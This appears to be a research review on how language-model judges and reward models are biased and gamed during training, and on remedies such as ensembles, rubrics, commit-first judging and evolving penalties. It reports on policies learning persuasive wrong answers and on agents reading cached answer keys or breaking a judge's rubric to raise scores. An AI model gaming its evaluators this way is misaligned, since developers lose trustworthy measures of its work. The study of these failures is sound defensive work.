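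Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the same model's verdict was inconsistent between the two orders. The model picked whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the data the judge will label. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as two samples from one policy often are.

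Position bias is hard to exploit because the policy doesn't control where its answer appears. Suppose a judge picks the second answer regardless of content in 20% of pairs. If the order is random, about 10% of all labels will be wrong for this reason, but these errors won't consistently favour any kind of text, so they only weaken the training. The bias becomes dangerous when position is correlated with something else, for example if a script always puts the policy's answer second and another model's first.

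### Its own text, and its students' text

Judges may also favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten recent models gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers, and reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it added controls. Before the controls, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. These raw differences are weak evidence of bias because a good model's answers deserve higher scores.

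Other studies address the same difficulty by comparing the judge's assessment of an answer with another evaluator's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a gold judgment of the answer from the judge's score. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when the answer's source was hidden. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for answers from a judge's own model family, and the largest difference was only 0.035 standard deviations. Self-preference probably occurs in some judges and tasks, but these results don't support assuming it in every judge.

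If a judge gives its own text a fixed bonus, the bonus cancels when both answers come from the same policy, because a comparison uses only the difference between scores. The bonus can distort labels in datasets with several authors, including pairs with one answer from the policy and one from another model. Self-preference may also vary between answers from the same policy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that connects it to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. If a self-judging policy scores its own most predictable answers higher, each round would make them more common, much like the sharpening in Fu and colleagues' theory.

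A judge can also favour a policy that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the inflation of a model's evaluation score when its judge is related to the model that produced its training data. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, each on answers from one of three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B), then had the teachers compare the students' answers. For each pair of students, the leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

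The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero. Because the score measures only differences between judges, this could mean either that neither favoured its student or that the two tend to prefer similar answers. The teachers mostly couldn't recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

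With DPO, the score was only 5.2%, which corresponds to winning roughly 53% of comparisons under one judge and 47% under the other. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs leads to less memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the teachers in the DPO experiment only labelled pairs of answers, so their writing never entered the training data. Either way, a developer who evaluates a policy with the judge that labelled its pairs should expect a somewhat inflated result.

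### Formatting, and answers with nothing in them

Judges often reward how an answer looks. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on pairs made by removing a single feature, such as bold text, from answers that contained it, with 200 pairs per feature. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87.3% for links, 86.8% for emojis and 75.8% for lists. ArmoRM, the reward model in Xiao and colleagues' sampling experiments, preferred bold text 98% of the time but showed no preference on lists and favored answers without links. Changing the judge can therefore change which of these features the policy learns to add.

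These are older judges, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between verdicts and the difference in answer length was at most about 0.01 for each. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are sometimes better and even a fair judge should show some correlation. Their measure may therefore miss part of the effect. They used only one judging prompt and warn against concluding that the problem has gone away.

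A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, about as often as chance. After they added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, it preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. They then used the biased reward models to label answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on those labels with DPO. Llama already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after the training.

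An ordinary policy often makes plausible mistakes but almost never writes an empty answer, so training is less likely to find a judge's most glaring error, which is accepting a response that contains no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that strong language models make this error. For one kind of near-empty response, GPT-4o's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts as right) was as high as 35%. Reward models trained to resist such responses accepted almost none.

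### Mistakes that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the self-judging experiment mentioned earlier, is about mistakes of this ordinary kind. To see what self-judging does when most answers are wrong, its author, Chenyu Zhou, had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode off and room only for a final answer and a short trace. These restrictions held its accuracy at 21%, compared with 93% when it can reason.

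Each of the two rounds started with 128 training problems. The policy wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of answers to the same problem, using one it had accepted as the chosen answer and one it had rejected as the rejected answer. Zhou also compared the final answers with GSM8K's own answer key. This hidden answer check never appeared in a prompt or influenced a label, so the policy could learn to pass it only by being right.

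On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. To check whether the policy had just become a more lenient judge of itself, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out and contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding doesn't explain the change.

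The judge's labels, rather than DPO itself, widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy. When Zhou repeated the training with labels based on an exact match to the answer key, the gap hardly moved and accuracy rose by about 3 points. In the same comparison, training on the judge's labels raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Even with perfect labels, the policy could not learn to answer correctly much more often, because it had no room to reason.

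### Other judges made the same mistakes

If a policy had learned the quirks of a single judge, other judges should reject its wrong answers. Zhou therefore used models that were not used in training to judge the answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
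| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row is an ensemble that accepts an answer only when judges from all three model families accept it. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate in three runs that averaged 65%.

The judges' errors were correlated, but that explains only part of the failure, because each judge also accepted too many wrong answers on its own. If the three had erred independently at the rates in the table, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Zhou also used the ensemble's verdicts as training labels, hoping that a policy couldn't fool three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share that a Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble accepted rose from 56% to 85%.

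Other policies showed the same pattern less reliably. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs with no gain in accuracy, but it didn't rise in the other two. Selection without training also widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it rated highest. Its pass rate exceeded the share of programs that passed hidden tests by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the one picked from 16. The share that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

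### How much room there is for error

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth has a simple upper limit. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of right answers that the judge mistakenly rejects. The pass rate $p$ is made up of right answers that the judge accepts and wrong answers that it accepts:

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

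$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a,$$

because $f$ can't exceed 1 and $m$ can't be negative. With an accuracy of 20%, a false-positive rate of 92% and 3% of right answers rejected, the pass rate is 93% and the gap is 73 points, close to the ceiling of 80.

This bound can't fail when both quantities are measured at the same time, since no judge can pass more than all of the answers, although *More Convincing, Not More Correct* calls it falsifiable. It becomes a prediction only when $a$ is the accuracy before training, and even then it fails only if training makes the policy less accurate. The bound is useful mainly as a reminder that a judge has few chances to overrate a policy that gives few wrong answers.

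The results after self-judged training fit this picture.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before | Ceiling on gap | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, variations on GSM8K with written reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

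TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge was slightly too strict on it, and training didn't inflate its verdicts. In the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge was still poor at catching wrong answers after training. It accepted 54% of them, but there were few to accept.

A strict judge also limits the damage. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and self-judging inflated its pass rate less. Zhou's warning score for a planned run is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted by the judge, $f(1-a)$, measured before training. For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, the score was about 0.51.

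### Making the judge answer first

A judge shown a neat solution may just check whether it looks right. To prevent this, Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the solution if unsure. On 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

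If the judge solves a problem without being influenced by the answer it is grading, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate then can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% for this model. Under the recompute prompt, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently as instructed. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge towards it.

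Committing to an answer may not be the whole explanation, because the commit-first judge probably also reasoned more. Its committed answers were right 97% of the time, far more often than Qwen3-4B's answers without reasoning. The ordinary judge had to return its score in a fixed format within 256 tokens. The Gemma experiment explicitly gave the judge that solved problems first more room to reason, with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. Giving both judges the same room to reason would show how much is due to anchoring.

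Zhou generated training labels with a stricter version in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the hidden check. Accuracy stayed flat here too, so the remedy prevented the deception without improving the policy's arithmetic.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, this narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Software must also be able to match the answer exactly. A judge that solves 93% of GSM8K problems is in effect an answer key with some errors. Essays and advice have no such key, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

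### Predicting the first flaw

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether a developer could predict, before training, which of a judge's known flaws a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judges saw the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. Some judges still accepted responses that contained no mathematics, and earlier researchers had catalogued 14 kinds of these responses.

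For each kind, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy wrote it, $p$, and how often the judge accepted it, $f$. They call the product the flaw's exposure. Each training step used 256 answers, so

$$256\,p f$$

is the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect per step at the start of training. A flaw that the judge always accepts has no exposure if the policy never produces it, and neither does a common one that the judge always rejects.

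On its own, the policy wrote such responses only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers trained it to write them more often. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with the flawed responses, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each kind of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the data so that a flaw's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

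They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. In 12 runs, a kind of flawed response took hold, meaning that its share of the test answers rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up at the next check. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in only 2, and in 5 it had neither.

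Six further runs tested the idea more directly, with only two planted flaws in each. Together these made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the flaws so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions in advance. Two of the runs looked like this before training:

| Run | Flaw | How often written | How often accepted | Exposure |
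|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploited first | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| 1 | Other | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| 2 | Exploited first | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 2 | Other | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

Exposure predicted the winning flaw in all six runs. Acceptance alone would have predicted the wrong flaw in the first run, and frequency alone would have in the second. In four more runs, the researchers added a rule to the training that rejected one flaw, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure then predicted the winning flaw in three of the four runs, and acceptance alone in none.

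Exposure also roughly predicted when a flaw would take hold, with the number of steps being roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By the fitted formula, a flaw with an exposure of 2 takes hold after about 140 steps and one with an exposure of 4 after about 70. In the main runs, no planted flaw with a starting exposure below 1.92 took hold.

Acceptance alone predicted which flaws a policy would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and acceptance 0.937. The judge's general accuracy did not help predict exploitation. Policies exploited one judge in all three runs on hard prompts, although it was 97.9% accurate on their ordinary answers. They exploited a less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one run.

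### Why hard prompts, and what happens later

All of the exploitation happened on hard prompts, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on prompts that it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted flawed responses about equally often on both, so the difference must come from what an accepted response is worth. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight with a share $q$ accepted, each accepted answer gets a bonus of

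$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard prompts, which gave a passing answer a bonus of 1.9. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, and the bonus was 0.7. An empty answer that passes therefore gains more on hard prompts, where most other answers fail.

The same formula helps explain why exposure doesn't predict what comes after the first flaw. In six runs, a second flaw later took hold, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Once the first flaw appears in most of each group's answers, the average reward is close to that flaw's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts even more often can beat the average. The policy must also still write it occasionally. In one run, the flaw with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, so the first flaw stayed.

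The experiment is small and artificial in some ways. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters, the problems all had whole-number answers, and there was no KL penalty. Without planting, exposure would have been about 70 times too low to start exploitation, even with a judge that accepted all 14 flaws, and the three runs with an unplanted policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore show which flaw comes to dominate when a policy can exploit several, but not how a policy comes to produce such flaws naturally.

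### From accepted answers to preference pairs

Zhou's warning score and Lyu and colleagues' exposure are nearly the same calculation. Both multiply how often the policy makes an error by how often the judge accepts it. Wrong but plausible answers that the judge accepted made up about half of what Qwen3-4B wrote without reasoning. Empty and similar responses, whether or not a judge would accept them, made up only about 1 in 9,000 of the small policy's answers before planting. A high false-positive rate on empty answers is alarming in a test of the judge, but plausible mistakes are likely to do more damage in training because they are far more common.

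Exposure needs one correction for preference pairs, because a flawed answer can end up on either side of a pair. Suppose that a flaw appears in a share $p$ of candidates, that the judge accepts it with probability $f$, and that it accepts a share $q$ of all candidates. If we draw the chosen answer at random from the accepted candidates and the rejected one from the rest, the flaw appears in $pf/q$ of the chosen answers and $p(1-f)/(1-q)$ of the rejected ones. The difference is

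$$\frac{p\,(f-q)}{q(1-q)}.$$

DPO should therefore make the flaw more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer. For example, a flaw might appear in 1% of candidates, and the judge might accept it 60% of the time. On hard prompts with $q = 0.2$, it appears in 3% of chosen answers and 0.5% of rejected ones, so the policy learns to produce it. On easy prompts with $q = 0.64$, those shares are 0.9% and 1.1%, so training slightly discourages it. Lyu and colleagues tested a score for GRPO with the same numerator, $p(f-q)$. It predicted exploitation a little better than exposure did, mainly because it was lower for flaws on easy prompts. Nobody has yet run their experiment with DPO, so the prediction for preference pairs rests only on this calculation.

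In Zhou's experiment, the judge initially accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. By the same arithmetic, if the training problems resembled the test problems, about 72% of the chosen answers and 97% of the rejected ones were wrong, so roughly 70% of the pairs compared two wrong answers. The labels favoured right answers overall, but the policy could hardly become more accurate without reasoning. It could learn to tell mistakes the judge accepted from mistakes it rejected, which is what most of the pairs taught.

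Prompts that the policy usually fails are therefore the riskiest source of judged pairs. The filters described earlier, which require a high score for the chosen answer, offer little protection because a convincing mistake also gets a high score. A known answer, or a judge that can solve the problem independently, does protect against such mistakes. If neither is available, the developer could drop prompts that the policy rarely gets right. This would remove many pairs in which both answers are wrong, but it would also remove the problems from which the policy has most to learn.

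Lyu and colleagues' timing formula doesn't apply to DPO. GRPO samples new answers at every step, so a flaw that the judge rewards becomes more common and is rewarded more often within the same run. A round of DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so a flaw's share of them can't grow until the next round of sampling. Graded scores also change the calculation, because if the developer pairs the best of several candidates with the worst, an answer with the flaw has to get the top grade to be preferred, not just a passing one.

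Measuring exposure also requires a list of flaws and a way to detect each one. A developer can count empty responses, bold text or stock phrases in a few thousand samples before training. Plausible mistakes have no such easily detected feature, so the developer can measure their frequency only on questions whose answers are already known. For open-ended requests, where language-model judges are most needed, there may be no such questions.

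## Detecting and limiting the gaming of a judge

No developer can list all of a judge's flaws before training. The available remedies make the judge harder to game, limit how much training optimizes for its score, or check the trained policy against something it was not trained on. None has proved reliable alone.

### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model has an odd quirk, others trained separately may not share it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They then scored each answer by the five models' mean, by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

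$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5).$$

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 4.0. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, because of a single outlier. Its lowest score is 0.4, against 0.9 for the first answer, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance penalty cuts its score to 0.22. Both conservative rules therefore pick the first answer.

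Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' set-up, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In PPO, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

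Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In best-of-n summarisation, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining.

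Reinforcement learning still led the policy to exploit errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of answers in the dialogue data contained lists, but roughly half of the policy's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual consistency instead, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ usefully on borderline answers but contain the same errors on answers far from the training data. The variance in scores for those distant answers is small, so a penalty on variance deducts almost nothing.

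Combining scores from several reward models can also fail because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt. One model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, and taking the minimum would then use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

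An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods that train small add-on weights or average the parameters of several reward models. But the members of these ensembles share pretraining, which limited the weaker ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Using models from different companies does not guarantee protection against gaming either, since Zhou's ensemble of three model families failed.

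### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric replaces the single mark with a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Developers can then see where an answer earned its points.

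Researchers can detect gaming by having other models check each criterion the judge credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited were rejected by all three panel members. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In over a third of the errors, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In most of the others,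 the judge credited something the answer only implied or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric, however. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

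Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence for this cause is correlational, and they trained only one policy per setting. The reversal is still striking, especially since language-model judges often favour longer answers but here preferred the shorter ones.

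To find out when gaming starts, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the reward. The rubric score rose by 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one of four features, which were certain words, a set format, a blessing and self-praise. They measured quality by the score without this bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On a separate instruction-following test, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7.

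Gaming began between step 68 and step 478. On both datasets, it began earlier for features that were more common in good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and gaming with it took more than 450 steps to begin. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary learning makes features that accompany good answers more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Each dataset had only three gamed runs, so the pattern is plausible but not established. The planted bonus was also large, and the "clean" score came from a language-model judge with its own flaws.

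Two recent methods protect rubrics in other ways. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. According to that paper, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. Random omission may keep a policy from relying on one easily faked criterion, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

### Answers checked by rule or by running them

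Persuasive writing doesn't change whether an answer matches an answer key or passes a set of tests, which is why exact labels prevented the gaming in Zhou's experiment. A model can still game these checks by exploiting the software around them.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to raise a score. In one case, the rewrite replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, so the scoring program silently filled in 3 out of 5 every time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

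In another case, agents found the answer key among cached files and passed all 47 tests. Without access to files, they passed 68.1%. One of the 47 tests had a reference answer that no honest analysis could produce, so the perfect score showed that the agents had cheated. Wahi now recommends including an impossible test in every suite.

Rules can also reject good answers. One of Wahi's rules took the number of words that a quotation shared with the reference passage, divided it by the number of words that appeared in either, and required a result of at least 0.5. Quoting only the 18 relevant words from a 40-word passage would score 0.45 and fail. A policy trained on that rule would learn to quote more than the reader needs.

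### Stopping early and staying close

Early stopping requires no extra training, but the training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. With the weaker judge, the panel's score had already peaked around the middle of training.

They found a stopping signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers $y$, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric:

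$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\Big),$$

averaged over prompts and samples, where $C$ is the rubric. The average is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy comes to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in front of it. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

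But the panel also used the rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The signal can therefore show that a policy is fooling its judge, but not that the rubric leaves out something important.

Keeping the policy near the reference model is an even cruder remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in effect only stopped training sooner, and a policy can move a given distance by improving its answers as easily as by gaming the judge. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty works best as a supplement to a more robust judge. When a run has already gone wrong, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than continuing with a better judge, since the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained continuously never recovered.

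### Penalties written during training

Rule-checked rewards can support much longer training than preference reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to extend training on a preference reward model by penalising gaming as it appears. Their method, Dynalize, changes the reward at step $t$ to

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y).$$

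Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list of penalties, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for bad habits in those that scored above average. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and only for a habit it finds in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every training answer against the list. A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

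Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and short-story writing. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the outside test was MindEval, which scores simulated conversations from 1 to 6. The short-story reward model was trained on readers' preferences, and the outside test was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100. In the table, "late" is the average over checkpoints from step 150 to step 200.

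| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the test scores fell. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Such habits also spread to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

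Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would recover about two thirds of Dynalize's advantage late in training for counselling and three fifths for stories, but finding that checkpoint requires an outside test. The remaining gain from Dynalize is still useful.

The only baseline was the reward model alone. A fixed list of penalties or an ensemble might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the updating matters. Language models did all the evaluation, mainly GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. Two other models re-rated the counselling conversations and found a similar or larger final lead. About half of the late lead in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural, unformulaic language and so overlaps heavily with the penalties.

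Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted answers free of the discovered habits with answers that showed them. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy gamed it again, mostly through different habits, so the repair evidently left many other flaws in place.

A developer using DPO could subtract the penalties before choosing each pair and update the list between rounds, though Baldo and colleagues tested the method only with reinforcement learning. In either case, the method can't detect a habit until the policy shows it, and a badly written penalty could suppress good behavior.

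### An evaluator that differs in kind

A final evaluator from another company may still miss the same flaws as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of evaluators from three companies missed the loss of quality when it used the training rubric, and detected it only when judging which answer was better overall.

Shared training data can also hide gaming. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones. When they switched to PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, they found more policies whose win rates fell as KL divergence grew. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some policies that had learned to game the bonus did about as well as before on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge. They suspect that this judge also gave higher scores to the habits those policies had learned.

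An evaluator differs in kind from the judge when it relies on different information, such as a known answer, the result of running the code, or a person's check of the facts. Another language model with the same instructions mostly doesn't qualify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests intermediate checks, such as comparing the results of several rubrics and verifying the reasoning steps an answer claims to have taken. These checks cost less than human labels and can help people find suspicious answers.

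### Keeping a held-out sample

The judge also needs a test on labels that nobody used to tune it. Wahi tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until its 1-to-5 ratings exactly matched the human ratings on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched the human ratings on 51.9% of the full suite of 54 directories. If the full suite includes the original 15, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

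Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated to their ratings labelled the rest, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model. The 80% comes from only 15 items, so its standard error is about 10 points. Still, a developer who trusted the tuning result would have badly overestimated the judge.

Revising the rubric's wording did not improve agreement, which was 46.3% at the start and 42.6% after four revisions. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only five directories.

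A held-out sample stays useful only if it is kept out of the optimisation loop. Wahi fixes the split before optimisation starts and gives the optimiser neither the held-out cases nor the reasons for failures on them. Even the overall score leaks a little information whenever a developer uses it to choose between policies. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If ten equally good policies had independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would beat the average by nearly 4 points by chance, so it helps to keep a second sample for the final policy only.

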